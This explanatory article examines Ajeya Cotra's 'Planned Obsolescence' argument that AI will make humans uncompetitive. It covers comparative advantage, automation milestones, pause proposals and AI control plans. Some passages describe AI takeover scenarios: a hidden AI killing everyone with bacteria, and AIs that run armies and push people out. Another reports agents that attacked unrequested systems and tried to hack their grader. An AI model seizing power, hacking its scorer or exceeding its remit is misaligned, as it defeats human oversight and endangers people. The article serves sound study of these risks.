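# Human obsolescence as an AI risk: the "Planned Obsolescence" view

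## The newsletter and the argument that people will become uncompetitive

In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence is the prospect that AI systems will do the world's work so well and so cheaply that firms, armies and governments no longer need people for it. Machines have made particular skills useless many times, but the worry about AI is wider because it covers management, strategy and government as well as labor. Some researchers think an AI system could seize power far more easily in a world that already ran on AI. Others think people in such a world could lose their influence over the future even without a seizure of power.

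*Planned Obsolescence* is a newsletter about this prospect. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper launched it as a blog in March 2023 with seven posts. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and told the 80,000 Hours podcast that month that her work had been "all AI all the time" for about three years. In their announcement, she and Piper explained that much of their thinking was unwritten or contained in long technical reports, and that they wanted to reach readers outside specialist forums. In the opening post, *What we're doing here*, Cotra described an attempt to think ahead to a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. Several other posts, including "Situational awareness" and "Playing the training game", concern what an AI might learn during training.

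Posts became rare after October 2023. The *Planned Obsolescence* page on Ghost, the platform that hosted the blog, shows only two in the following thirteen months, both by Luca Righetti. On January 5, 2026, Cotra announced in *Self-sufficient AI* that the newsletter had moved to Substack and that she was its editor.

### The obsolescence regime

Cotra explained the idea behind the newsletter's name in the Guardian in July 2023. AI systems were taking on more and more open-ended work, and Cotra called the end point of that trend the "obsolescence regime", a state in which, for any task you want done, you would rather ask an AI than a person. People who do not rely on AI cannot compete in such a world.

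This definition is about what buyers of work prefer. It does not require an AI to be conscious, hostile, or even smarter than people, since an AI that does a job as well as a person for a hundredth of the price will still get the work. The argument that the world is heading there is roughly as follows.

1. AI systems become cheaper and faster than people at each task, and perhaps better at it.
2. Firms and armies that let AI systems make decisions beat those that leave decisions to people.
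3. No firm or country can hold back alone without losing to its rivals.
4. So decisions pass to AI systems, along with the labor.

The argument doesn't require anyone to want this outcome. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who holds the related view that people could lose their influence gradually, with no takeover, told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure would force the change even on a civilization in which everyone loved humans and would rather empower them. The argument is therefore hard to rebut by pointing to people's good intentions, and it depends heavily on how strong the competitive pressure is.

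Whether AI is getting cheaper and better at each task depends a lot on what counts as a task. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, reports two tests whose results seem to conflict. For GDPVal, OpenAI's economists drew up 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that account for a large share of US output. Each task took professionals seven hours on average. On 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT 5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time. The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI, uses freelance projects that take a person several days. The best system tested as of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 Cowork, met the human standard on 4.17 percent of them.

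Some arithmetic from Cotra's 2023 interview helps to reconcile them. Cotra estimated that people get routine computer steps right about 99.99 percent of the time, while models of that period managed 80 or 90 percent on many things. Signing up for a web service might take 20 such steps. If errors are independent, a model that is right 90 percent of the time at each step completes all 20 about 12 percent of the time, while a person at 99.99 percent almost always does. A model can therefore seem nearly as accurate as a person on each step and still be useless for the job. But its completion rate can also jump suddenly, rising to 82 percent if its accuracy per step reaches 99 percent.

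This is a reason to be careful with low scores. Tawil also cites preliminary results from an MIT working paper, which suggest that AI systems are improving steadily at many kinds of real work. The premise that AI will get better at most tasks looks strong. No one has shown that this is true of "each task", and Tawil expects a lasting preference for humans in some roles, but the argument only requires AI to lead in the work that determines whether firms and states win or lose.

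**Do those who let AI decide beat those who do not?** A guest of the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez said that armies are divided into squads, platoons and battalions because no human commander can direct 10,000 soldiers one by one. An AI might coordinate them all directly and react to the enemy in real time, which no human staff could do.

One objection to this argument concerns reliability. Tawil describes measurements by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier. A firm whose AI is right 99 percent of the time may still have to check all of its work, because one bad spreadsheet can cost millions. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accordingly predicts that economic transformation will take decades and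 that the division of labor will leave people in control.

The premise also conflates using AI with letting AI decide. A firm with AI analysts and a human boss may well beat a firm with no AI, but that doesn't show whether it would beat a firm with an AI boss. The firm that keeps a human check should win as long as the errors the check catches would cost more than the delay. Discussing AI companies' plans to use AI in their own safety work, Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that checking everything slows the work down, while not checking gives the AIs the power to take over.

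In chess, having a person check the computer's moves stopped helping some time ago. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that computers alone would now crush teams of computers and people at winning as many games as possible per dollar. The human partner can at best defer on every move. The biggest open question in the argument is probably whether corporate strategy or war will go the same way. Chess has fixed rules and a quick, clear result, so everyone can see that the human adds nothing. A merger may take ten years to judge, and people will still disagree about whether it worked. That should slow the handover of decisions to AI, but it also means that a board could hand over too early and not find out.

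The philosopher John Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, treats automation as a collective action problem, in which choices that are sensible for each party may produce a result that none of them would choose. Companies automate to gain on their rivals. Governments could restrain them, but governments also want growth and innovation, so they are under competitive pressure too.

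This pressure is uneven, though. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Her reasons are specific to that industry, which is lightly regulated and has a culture that embraces new technology. Neither is true of hospitals, and a court that keeps its human judges does not go bankrupt. The premise is convincing for AI companies and for armies that face a serious enemy. For much of the rest of society, holding back would be a disadvantage but not a fatal one, and people often put up with inefficient arrangements.

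The word "alone" also matters. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper wrote in 2023 that the most important step was to pause when the next model would be powerful enough to "obsolete humans entirely". That advice would be pointless if competition made the outcome certain. More recently, Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* reported that over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort, which amounted to asking for a pause button. This fits the premise, because people who thought their own employer could stop would have less reason to ask the government to act.

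*Intelligence Curse*, an essay on the economics of powerful AI, predicts that automation will move through organizations from the bottom to the top. Tawil reports that Stanford researchers found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no such change for older workers. This would fit the start of such a process, though other researchers dispute AI's effect on the labor market. Even if AI caused the decline, the loss of junior jobs would not show that AI is taking over executive decisions.

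Leaders might hand decisions to AI while keeping all their formal powers. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wondering what happens if a president "cannot do better than following" the recommendations of a future ChatGPT. Such a president could still legally refuse, but if each refusal predictably led to a worse result, and rivals abroad were following their own AIs, a sensible president would seldom do so. Because formal powers would not change, this step of the argument is more plausible than it first sounds, and the shift would be harder to observe.

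### Comparative advantage and the price of an hour

Economists' standard reply to the claim that machines will leave people with nothing to do is the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it cannot do everything at once, so it makes sense to use AI where its lead is largest and people where it is smallest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle and agrees that there will always be some wage at which a person is worth hiring.

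Suppose an AI needs one minute to draft a contract that takes a person an hour. If AI time rents at $60 an hour, the AI's contract costs $1, so no employer will pay a person more than $1 for the hour spent drafting the same contract. If AI time becomes scarce and rents at $6,000 an hour, the AI's contract costs $100 and the ceiling on the person's wage rises to $100 an hour, although neither has become better or worse at drafting. The ceiling on the hourly wage is *r* × *a* / *h*, where *r* is the hourly rent of AI time, and *a* and *h* are the times the AI and the person need for the task.

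Add another job, inspecting a building site, at which the AI is only three times as fast.

| Task | AI needs | Person needs | Wage ceiling with AI at $60 an hour | Wage ceiling with AI at $6,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | 1 minute | 1 hour | $1 | $100 |
| Inspecting a site | 20 minutes | 1 hour | $20 | $2,000 |

The person should inspect sites. Each inspection frees 20 minutes of AI time, enough to draft 20 more contracts, whereas the person could have drafted only one instead of doing the inspection. Everybody can gain from this, and the slower worker still has a job.

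So AI could overtake people at every task and still leave them employed, even well paid. But the principle doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level. The wage depends on *r*, which depends on how scarce AI time remains. Cotra and Piper say in *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, the newsletter's audio edition, that a lab whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times over. If AI workers became that plentiful and their rent fell to 60 cents an hour, the contract drafter's wage could be at most one cent. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, expects machines eventually to do everything people do for less than it costs to feed a person.

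Hiring also has costs of its own, which the formula leaves out. Duvenaud points out that firms would not want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if it were legal. If supervising our contract drafter costs $2 an hour, which is more than the $1 ceiling, the firm would lose $1 an hour even if the drafter worked for free, so the job disappears. At the $6,000 rent, the same $2 hardly matters.

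All this concerns jobs, and it applies poorly to decisions. A slow contract drafter still adds to the number of contracts a firm produces, but a firm needs only one pricing policy. Imagine a retailer with $100 million in yearly sales whose AI would set prices well enough to add 1 percent of sales to profit, compared with the human manager. Keeping the human in charge would forgo $1 million in profit a year, even if the manager worked for free. Scarce AI time would help the manager little, since a hundred hours at $6,000 an hour would cost $600,000, which is still less than the gain.

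If anything, then, scarce AI time would go to high-stakes decisions first, because an hour of it is worth most there. People might therefore lose executive jobs before construction jobs. The example assumes that the AI chooses better by the owner's own standards and that the owner can tell. Both assumptions are uncertain, as they were in the comparison with chess. An owner might also enjoy being in charge and accept worse results to stay there, as long as the business could still compete.

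Duvenaud's main reply to the economists relies on norms more than on wages. Duvenaud expects that once machines are better, people will think it irresponsible of anyone to involve a human in something important. Putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would seem like letting a child perform it on Take Your Kid to Work Day. Danaher imagines the same shift for cars. If self-driving vehicles prove much safer, people could come to see human driving as morally equivalent to drunk driving, or at least as a "moral luxury" for which they reproach themselves.

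If such a norm took hold, human surgeons could not regain work by accepting lower wages. But the norm would require machines to be more reliable than people, or at least to be thought so, and the law now often favors people by reserving work for licensed professionals. The reply is most persuasive in fields like driving and surgery, where safety records can be compared. It is weaker for government, because many people think citizens should have a say in how they are ruled whether or not they rule well, and a better record of decisions would not by itself settle that question.

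### What "obsolete" means

Norms can also change before the facts do, and Danaher's paper provides terms for describing this. Danaher defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used, measured against some goal or standard, so it is always comparative. The "human computers" who once did arithmetic for scientists and armies kept their skill, but digital machines raised the standard beyond their reach. People can also become obsolete because their own abilities decline or because society changes what it wants, but in Cotra's argument the cause is a rival's improvement.

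Danaher then draws two distinctions. Obsolescence is *actual* when a person cannot meet the standard, and *perceived* when the person, or everyone else, merely believes they cannot, as often happens to the elderly. It is *narrow* when it affects a few activities and *general* when it affects many, conceivably all. Combining these distinctions gives four forms. Both narrow forms have been common throughout history, and Danaher thinks perceived-general obsolescence is quite possible, since a whole population could come to believe it had nothing left to offer.

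Danaher doubts one form, actual-general obsolescence, which the paper's abstract calls incoherent. The body of the paper gives two reasons. First, people do not have a finite list of purposes that machines could eventually take over, because they keep inventing new ones. Second, people value some activities for their own sake. Human chess tournaments thrive even though computers have long outplayed people, and friends likewise do not become redundant when a better machine exists.

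The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract and rates this form only as "uncertain". Catastrophic injury can leave a person unable to do anything. People may also lose out to other people in activities they value for their own sake. And a society committed to the work ethic may fail to find new roles for those it no longer needs, leaving them generally obsolete in practice, regardless of what is possible in principle.

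Little of this bears on the obsolescence regime. Cotra's definition covers *any* task you might want done, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. People may well keep inventing new purposes, but that won't keep them competitive if AI is general enough to take up each new kind of work as it appears. The point about activities valued for their own sake is sound but concerns something else. Cotra and Danaher both use chess as an example, and both are right about it. People still love to play, and a human partner is still no help to anyone who only wants to win. Read literally, "any task" does go too far, since we want some things from a person because it is a person, but success in markets and wars doesn't depend on those things.

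Danaher is fairly cheerful about obsolescence, and proposes that societies welcome it and stop measuring the value of a life by its usefulness. That would reassure someone who feared a world of idle and purposeless people. Cotra worries instead about who makes the decisions. Danaher's proposal would require a society to rebuild its institutions around people its economy no longer needs, and the society could do so only while those people still had the power to decide on it.

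## How reliance on AI changes the case for a takeover

For the Guardian article *Five ways AI might destroy the world*, Rose (2023) asked five researchers what could go wrong. Cotra described the obsolescence regime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a very different account of how AI might end humanity. He expects an AI much smarter than people to want them dead.

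In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI works in secret. It first hires people online to do physical work for it. It then puts something on the internet that carries out further steps where nobody can watch, and builds its own version of civilization's infrastructure, in a week if it can. If it can solve certain problems in biology, it makes a tiny molecular laboratory and releases bacteria that kill everyone in the same second, because people who saw others dying might launch nuclear weapons. It kills people partly to prevent them from building a rival. Its other projects might kill them anyway, for instance by running so many fusion plants that the oceans boil.

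In Cotra's scenario, the AIs need none of this because, by the time they turn on people, they already run the police, the military and the biggest companies, invent technology and develop policy. If they wanted to push humans out, they would have "lots of levers to pull".

This scenario requires fewer assumptions than a sudden takeover, in which an AI with little granted authority seizes power quickly and by surprise. Cotra's AIs do not have to build up power in secret, because people have openly given it to them. They do not need abilities far beyond the human level, since AI generals about as good as human ones could stage a coup, as human generals have many times. They also do not need exotic technology, because they can use ordinary weapons.

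The AIs would still need some secrecy, because if people learned early enough that the AIs meant to cooperate against them, they could try to take back the authority they had given them. But a country that dismissed its AI generals would be unable to defend itself against any rival that kept its own. Leaders would therefore want strong evidence of a plot before they acted, so the AIs would not have to be perfectly careful.

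Cotra's scenario still requires AIs that seek power and can coordinate, and neither is certain. AI systems from competing companies, working for rival governments, might never unite. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. So AIs can coordinate in ways their makers did not intend. But these agents all came from one company, and they seem to have sought a good score more than power over people.

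Cotra's scenario, unlike Yudkowsky's, also depends on people handing over the police and the army to AI. Anyone who doubts that competition will force them to do so should find Cotra's scenario less likely, but that doubt is no reason to find Yudkowsky's less likely.

Cotra compares people in the obsolescence regime to children today. Whether the world is good for a child depends mostly on whether adults are acting in the child's interests. A child cannot fix a bad home by working harder or negotiating. People who relied on AI for everything might live very well, but that would depend on the AIs' goals.

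Comparing people who rely on AI to children who rely on their parents is too comforting in some ways. Most parents love their children, for biological reasons that don't apply to AI. Teachers and courts sometimes step in when parents fail, and children eventually grow up. On the other hand, people get to train the AIs they will rely on, which children can't do with their parents. Much would depend on alignment, which for Cotra means only that an AI does not want to deliberately disregard its designers' intent. People would have to get this right before the handover, because afterward they might have nobody else to turn to.

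### Obsolescence need not be slow

Cotra's scenario may not be slower than Yudkowsky's, even though a world that runs on AI sounds like it would take decades to build. A 2023 post in Cotra and Piper's newsletter, "Continuous doesn't mean slow", explains why. If a lab had AIs equivalent to 100,000 times its human workforce and put them to work on AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. For a lab with 1,000 employees, that would be the equivalent of 100 million workers. Each model might be only slightly better than the one before, but the improvements would come very quickly.

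Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much lower than the point a millimeter away, but the descent would still kill you. The post discusses the work of researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

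Cotra uses "takeoff speed" to mean how fast the world changes once AI can do the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. In her 2026 Planned Obsolescence post, *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, she imagines that AI reaches this point in 2028 in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring.

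People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would spend some months improving its own software while physical technology hardly changed, then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. On the "slow" view, AI also improves AI, but progress speeds up only as machines take over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. Outsiders would see it coming sooner, but the world would still become unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most skeptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI making research modestly faster or just keeping it from slowing down.

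So even a "slow" takeoff could make people obsolete quickly. But firms and governments may not adopt AI as fast as it improves. Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its impact on a given field grows, which depends much more on deployment decisions. This creates a difficulty for Cotra's scenario. If a single lab reached vastly superhuman AI within months, before armies and police forces had handed any control to AI, people would still run those forces, and the danger would look more like the one Yudkowsky describes.

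Cotra expects AI to outdo the best human experts at all remote computer work, probably in the early 2030s. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she argued that weaker systems will already have spread to many places by then. Such early adoption is plausible for companies, but a defense ministry can take longer than a few months to approve a contract.

Speed and the seizure of power are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

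| How fast the world changes | AIs seize power | AIs do not seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Within months or a few years | A hidden AI kills everyone at once, or AIs that took command of armies in a crash program turn on people | Firms and governments rush to hand most decisions to AI, and the AIs go on following instructions |
| Over decades | AIs come to run the police, armies and companies one after another, then cooperate to push people out | People slowly come to depend on AI for everything, and no AI ever tries to take over |

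The cases in the right-hand column may still be unsafe, since people might lose their influence even if no AI wanted power. Reliance on AI makes a takeover easier whether takeoff is fast or slow, but a slower takeoff gives people longer to notice the danger and change course.

### Using AI to make AI safe

AI companies already plan to rely on AI to keep AI under control, a job in which mistakes could be fatal. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their published safety plans that they expect to give AIs a growing role in safety work.

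Once AI automates AI research, progress that people expected to take ten or even thirty years might arrive in a year or two, and safety researchers working at a human pace could not keep up. Cotra would therefore redirect as much AI labor as possible from building stronger AI to protection. AIs could work on aligning the next generation of models, fix software vulnerabilities before attackers find them, and help defend against new diseases. She points out that police use cars and computers to fight crimes that those technologies made possible.

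AIs may produce more work than people can check. Imagine a lab with 100,000 AI safety researchers, each of which finishes one piece of work a day, and 500 people who can each check eight pieces a day. The people can check 4,000 pieces a day, or 4 percent of the total. The lab could use only those pieces and lose most of the speed it wanted the AIs for, or it could accept the other 96,000 unchecked and risk a misaligned AI slipping a flaw into the training of its successors. Other AIs could do the checking, but then the lab would have to trust them.

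Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that the plan makes least sense for alignment, because anyone who distrusts an AI will also distrust its advice on how to align AIs. The plan seemed more promising to him for problems like biodefense. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon later would have a reason to do biodefense badly too. If she is right, the lab cannot reserve its checkers for alignment research and accept the AIs' other work unchecked.

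Cotra is still fairly optimistic about the plan. The first AIs capable of this work need not be vastly superhuman, and she thinks control techniques, which are ways to get useful work from an AI without trusting it, could be enough for them. But the plan needs a window of at least six months or so in which AIs are good enough to help and not yet too powerful to control. It also depends on the order in which AIs gain skills. If they were brilliant at AI research but useless at everything else, they would shorten the time available without helping people use it.

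Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more doubtful. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland calls the companies' plans "nebulous" and does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help.

Cotra thinks companies under pressure from their rivals will probably not move much AI labor to safety, and she guesses that if the plan fails, this will be the reason, rather than sabotage. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart people might put 100 of them on safety, and the companies had made no real commitments about what share of their AI labor would go to it.

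She would also like to know what fraction of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This is a better measure of obsolescence than the share of code AI writes, which companies like to publicize, because it covers approving changes as well as writing them.

### Pausing, pacing and stopping

With more time, a lab could check more. In the Guardian in 2023, Cotra doubted that a one-time pause would do much, and wanted rules to limit how much bigger each model could be than the last. She said GPT-4's "brain" was about the size of a squirrel's, and that the next step should be something like a hedgehog's, with time for society to get used to it before anyone went further.

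But size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A small gain in accuracy at each step can make a model far more useful, as in the earlier example of signing up for a web service. If AIs find better training methods, the next model can be far more capable without being any bigger.

By 2026 Cotra was talking more about time than size. She told 80,000 Hours that if there were a clear sign that AI was about to go from automating AI research to being vastly superhuman within 12 months, she would vote to stretch the transition to ten years or more. She hopes for a pause just before that transition, but would rather advance gradually than stop for ten years and then advance all at once, because a slightly better AI might be much more useful, for example in biodefense, while still being controllable.

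Piper's proposal to pause just before a model that could "obsolete humans entirely" depends on knowing in advance which model that will be. Cotra does not think perfect scores on the benchmarks available when she was interviewed would show that an AI could take over the world. She thinks the clearest signal would be AI companies actually making discoveries faster, but admits that this would come very late. A government that wanted to pause in time would probably have to act on weaker evidence.

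Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. "The costs of caution", a post in Cotra and Piper's newsletter, argues that AI-driven progress could save countless lives and make everyone far healthier and wealthier. The hopes and the fears about AI both rest on the belief that it could do everything people can do and much more, so it is hard to take one seriously and dismiss the other.

Suppose advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then result in 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worth it if it cut the risk of AI killing all 8 billion of them by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is a small reduction to anyone who takes the risk seriously, but the calculation assumes that delay does reduce the risk.

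Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would not have reduced the risk much, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn from them how to control strong ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

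Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, came to consider slowing down wholly inadequate, after recommending a "pause button" for most of the time it took to write a book on the AI industry. Lovely argues that if the industry's project is to make everyone obsolete, the project itself is objectionable and people should stop it. Lovely also asks what it would mean to "align" machines that could replace everyone in a world ruled by despots. The question matters because an AI that faithfully served the dictator who had it built would count as aligned in Cotra's narrow sense. Lovely blames the industry for the belief that the project can't be stopped, and is confident that people can stop it if they organize. But they would need some way to bind every country that could build such an AI.

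Companies had taken far more modest steps by early December 2026. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown the same day, which is easier than carrying one out. Parekh adds that the head of the chip designer Nvidia had already disagreed.

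On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused model launches and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on stronger AI. Amodei wants a law that would make all companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

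Lifland estimated how much time these measures would gain, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
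| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The delays are short because research continues in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, even the longest delay is well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may well be a substantial loss for Anthropic, but that doesn't mean the world gains much time.

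*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, Häggström thought 85 would have been a better figure than 50, and that the driver should stop the car.

Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether Anthropic should be near the front at all. Amodei argues that a careful company in the lead can pull others toward safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic also induces others to do so.

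A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This partly addresses Cotra's worry about companies that never shift their effort, though she was at least as concerned about what companies use AI labor for.

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Acting alone, American companies could therefore slow down by about a year at most before losing their lead. The slowdown of ten years or more that Cotra would like would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would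 resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

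## How to tell when people are no longer needed

A government that wanted to act before people became obsolete would need a way to tell that this was approaching. Cotra's 2023 definition of the obsolescence regime is little help because it covers every task at once. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, published on Planned Obsolescence in spring 2026, she proposed testing one sector of the economy at a time by considering how far its output would fall if people could do none of its work.

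So far, losing all the people in a sector would always have cut its output by 100 percent. Farmers have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but if they all stopped work, the tractors would stand idle and everyone would still starve. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when losing the people would raise output.

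Suppose people and AIs together produce 100 units a year.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AIs | Greater loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below adequacy | 0 | Does not matter | People |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 | People (95 units, against 60) |
| Parity | 50 | 30 | AIs (70 units, against 50) |
| Supremacy | 105 | Does not matter | AIs (losing the people adds 5 units) |

The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because people and AIs make each other more productive. For the same reason, a sector can reach parity while people are still close to indispensable. If a sector that makes 100 units would make 5 without people and 3 without AIs, it has reached parity, but it would still lose 95 percent of its output if the people left. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent if farmers gave up their machines. If we apply her test to machinery in general,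 farming might reach parity almost as soon as machines could grow anything on their own.

In January 2026, before she had worked out these thresholds, Cotra forecast "full automation of AI R&D" on Planned Obsolescence. She defined it as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. In the example, the company would have to make more than 75 units without people, which Cotra places somewhat beyond parity. But if people without AIs could still make 90 units, a company that made 80 without people would pass the 25 percent test before reaching parity. That would be odd in a field that relies heavily on AI, and Cotra expects the two points to come at similar times. She imagines that even then people would set broad research goals, and thousands of AI agents would run the experiments.

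Computers have already reached supremacy in chess. A human partner who always defers to the computer doesn't weaken its play but still costs money, so supremacy depends on cost as well as skill. Similarly, the contract drafter lost the job once supervision cost more than the work was worth. The extra 5 units in the example could come just from spending the payroll on more computers.

### Six milestones

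Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. AI production covers everything physical that AI needs, including chip factories, the firms that equip them, and power plants. She expects these two sectors to set the pace for all the others. At research parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on better AI, up from thousands today. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining ore and making semiconductors, from far less data than current AIs need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

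*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives Cotra's median dates for the two parity milestones. Those dates also limit her forecasts for production adequacy and supremacy, since a sector can't reach adequacy after parity, or supremacy before it.

| Milestone | Cotra's forecast, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
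| AI research adequacy | Within a couple of years, and possibly already past |
| AI research parity | Median early 2030 |
| AI research supremacy | Within about a year of research parity |
| AI production adequacy | Median no later than mid-2032 |
| AI production parity | Median mid-2032 |
| AI production supremacy | Median no earlier than mid-2032 |

The medians for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart, but Cotra may well expect a shorter gap. Redwood Research explains in a post that each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, so the gap between the medians is longer than the typical wait between the two milestones. The post's own medians are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars.

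Cotra thinks that by the time AI reaches production supremacy, people would be worse than useless at any physical goal, such as launching a rocket or mining some ore, that you could explain to an alien and have the alien judge whether it was achieved. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. The alien test excludes things people want specifically from another person, which "any task" in the 2023 definition did not.

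### AI that could outlive people

Production adequacy is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, a set of AI systems and supporting machines and factories that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Self-sufficiency is the stricter standard because the AI systems must be able to sustain themselves indefinitely. If machines could make 5,000 chips a year without people while 10,000 wore out, production would be adequate, but the AI population would still shrink.

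Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to repair the power grid and data centers and to replace worn-out chips. To multiply, they could first make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Then they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power plants. Over longer periods they would need new sources of energy and materials, and they might have to cope with pollution from their own industry or prepare for geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take them well beyond human science.

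An AI that killed everyone before it could do all this would also destroy itself. This is why the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario builds its own infrastructure before it releases the bacteria. The argument assumes that the AI wants to go on existing and can judge correctly whether it would survive without people. A reckless or mistaken AI might kill everyone too early.

Cotra accepts that AIs could plausibly run the world while still depending on people for important physical work, and that they could become self-sufficient partly by tricking or coercing people into building what they need. So she doesn't want anyone to wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place. AIs could also become self-sufficient without taking over. In January she put the chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026 at 2.5 percent, and the chance of an AI population that had escaped all human control,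 and that even the US military could not stop, at 0.5 percent. By those estimates, if AIs did become self-sufficient by then, there would be at least an 80 percent chance that they had not irrecoverably escaped human control.

### Hands, repairs and the last 1 percent

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

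Lee's reporting on robots has made him cautious. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked and the company grew, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects maintenance costs and thin margins held them back.

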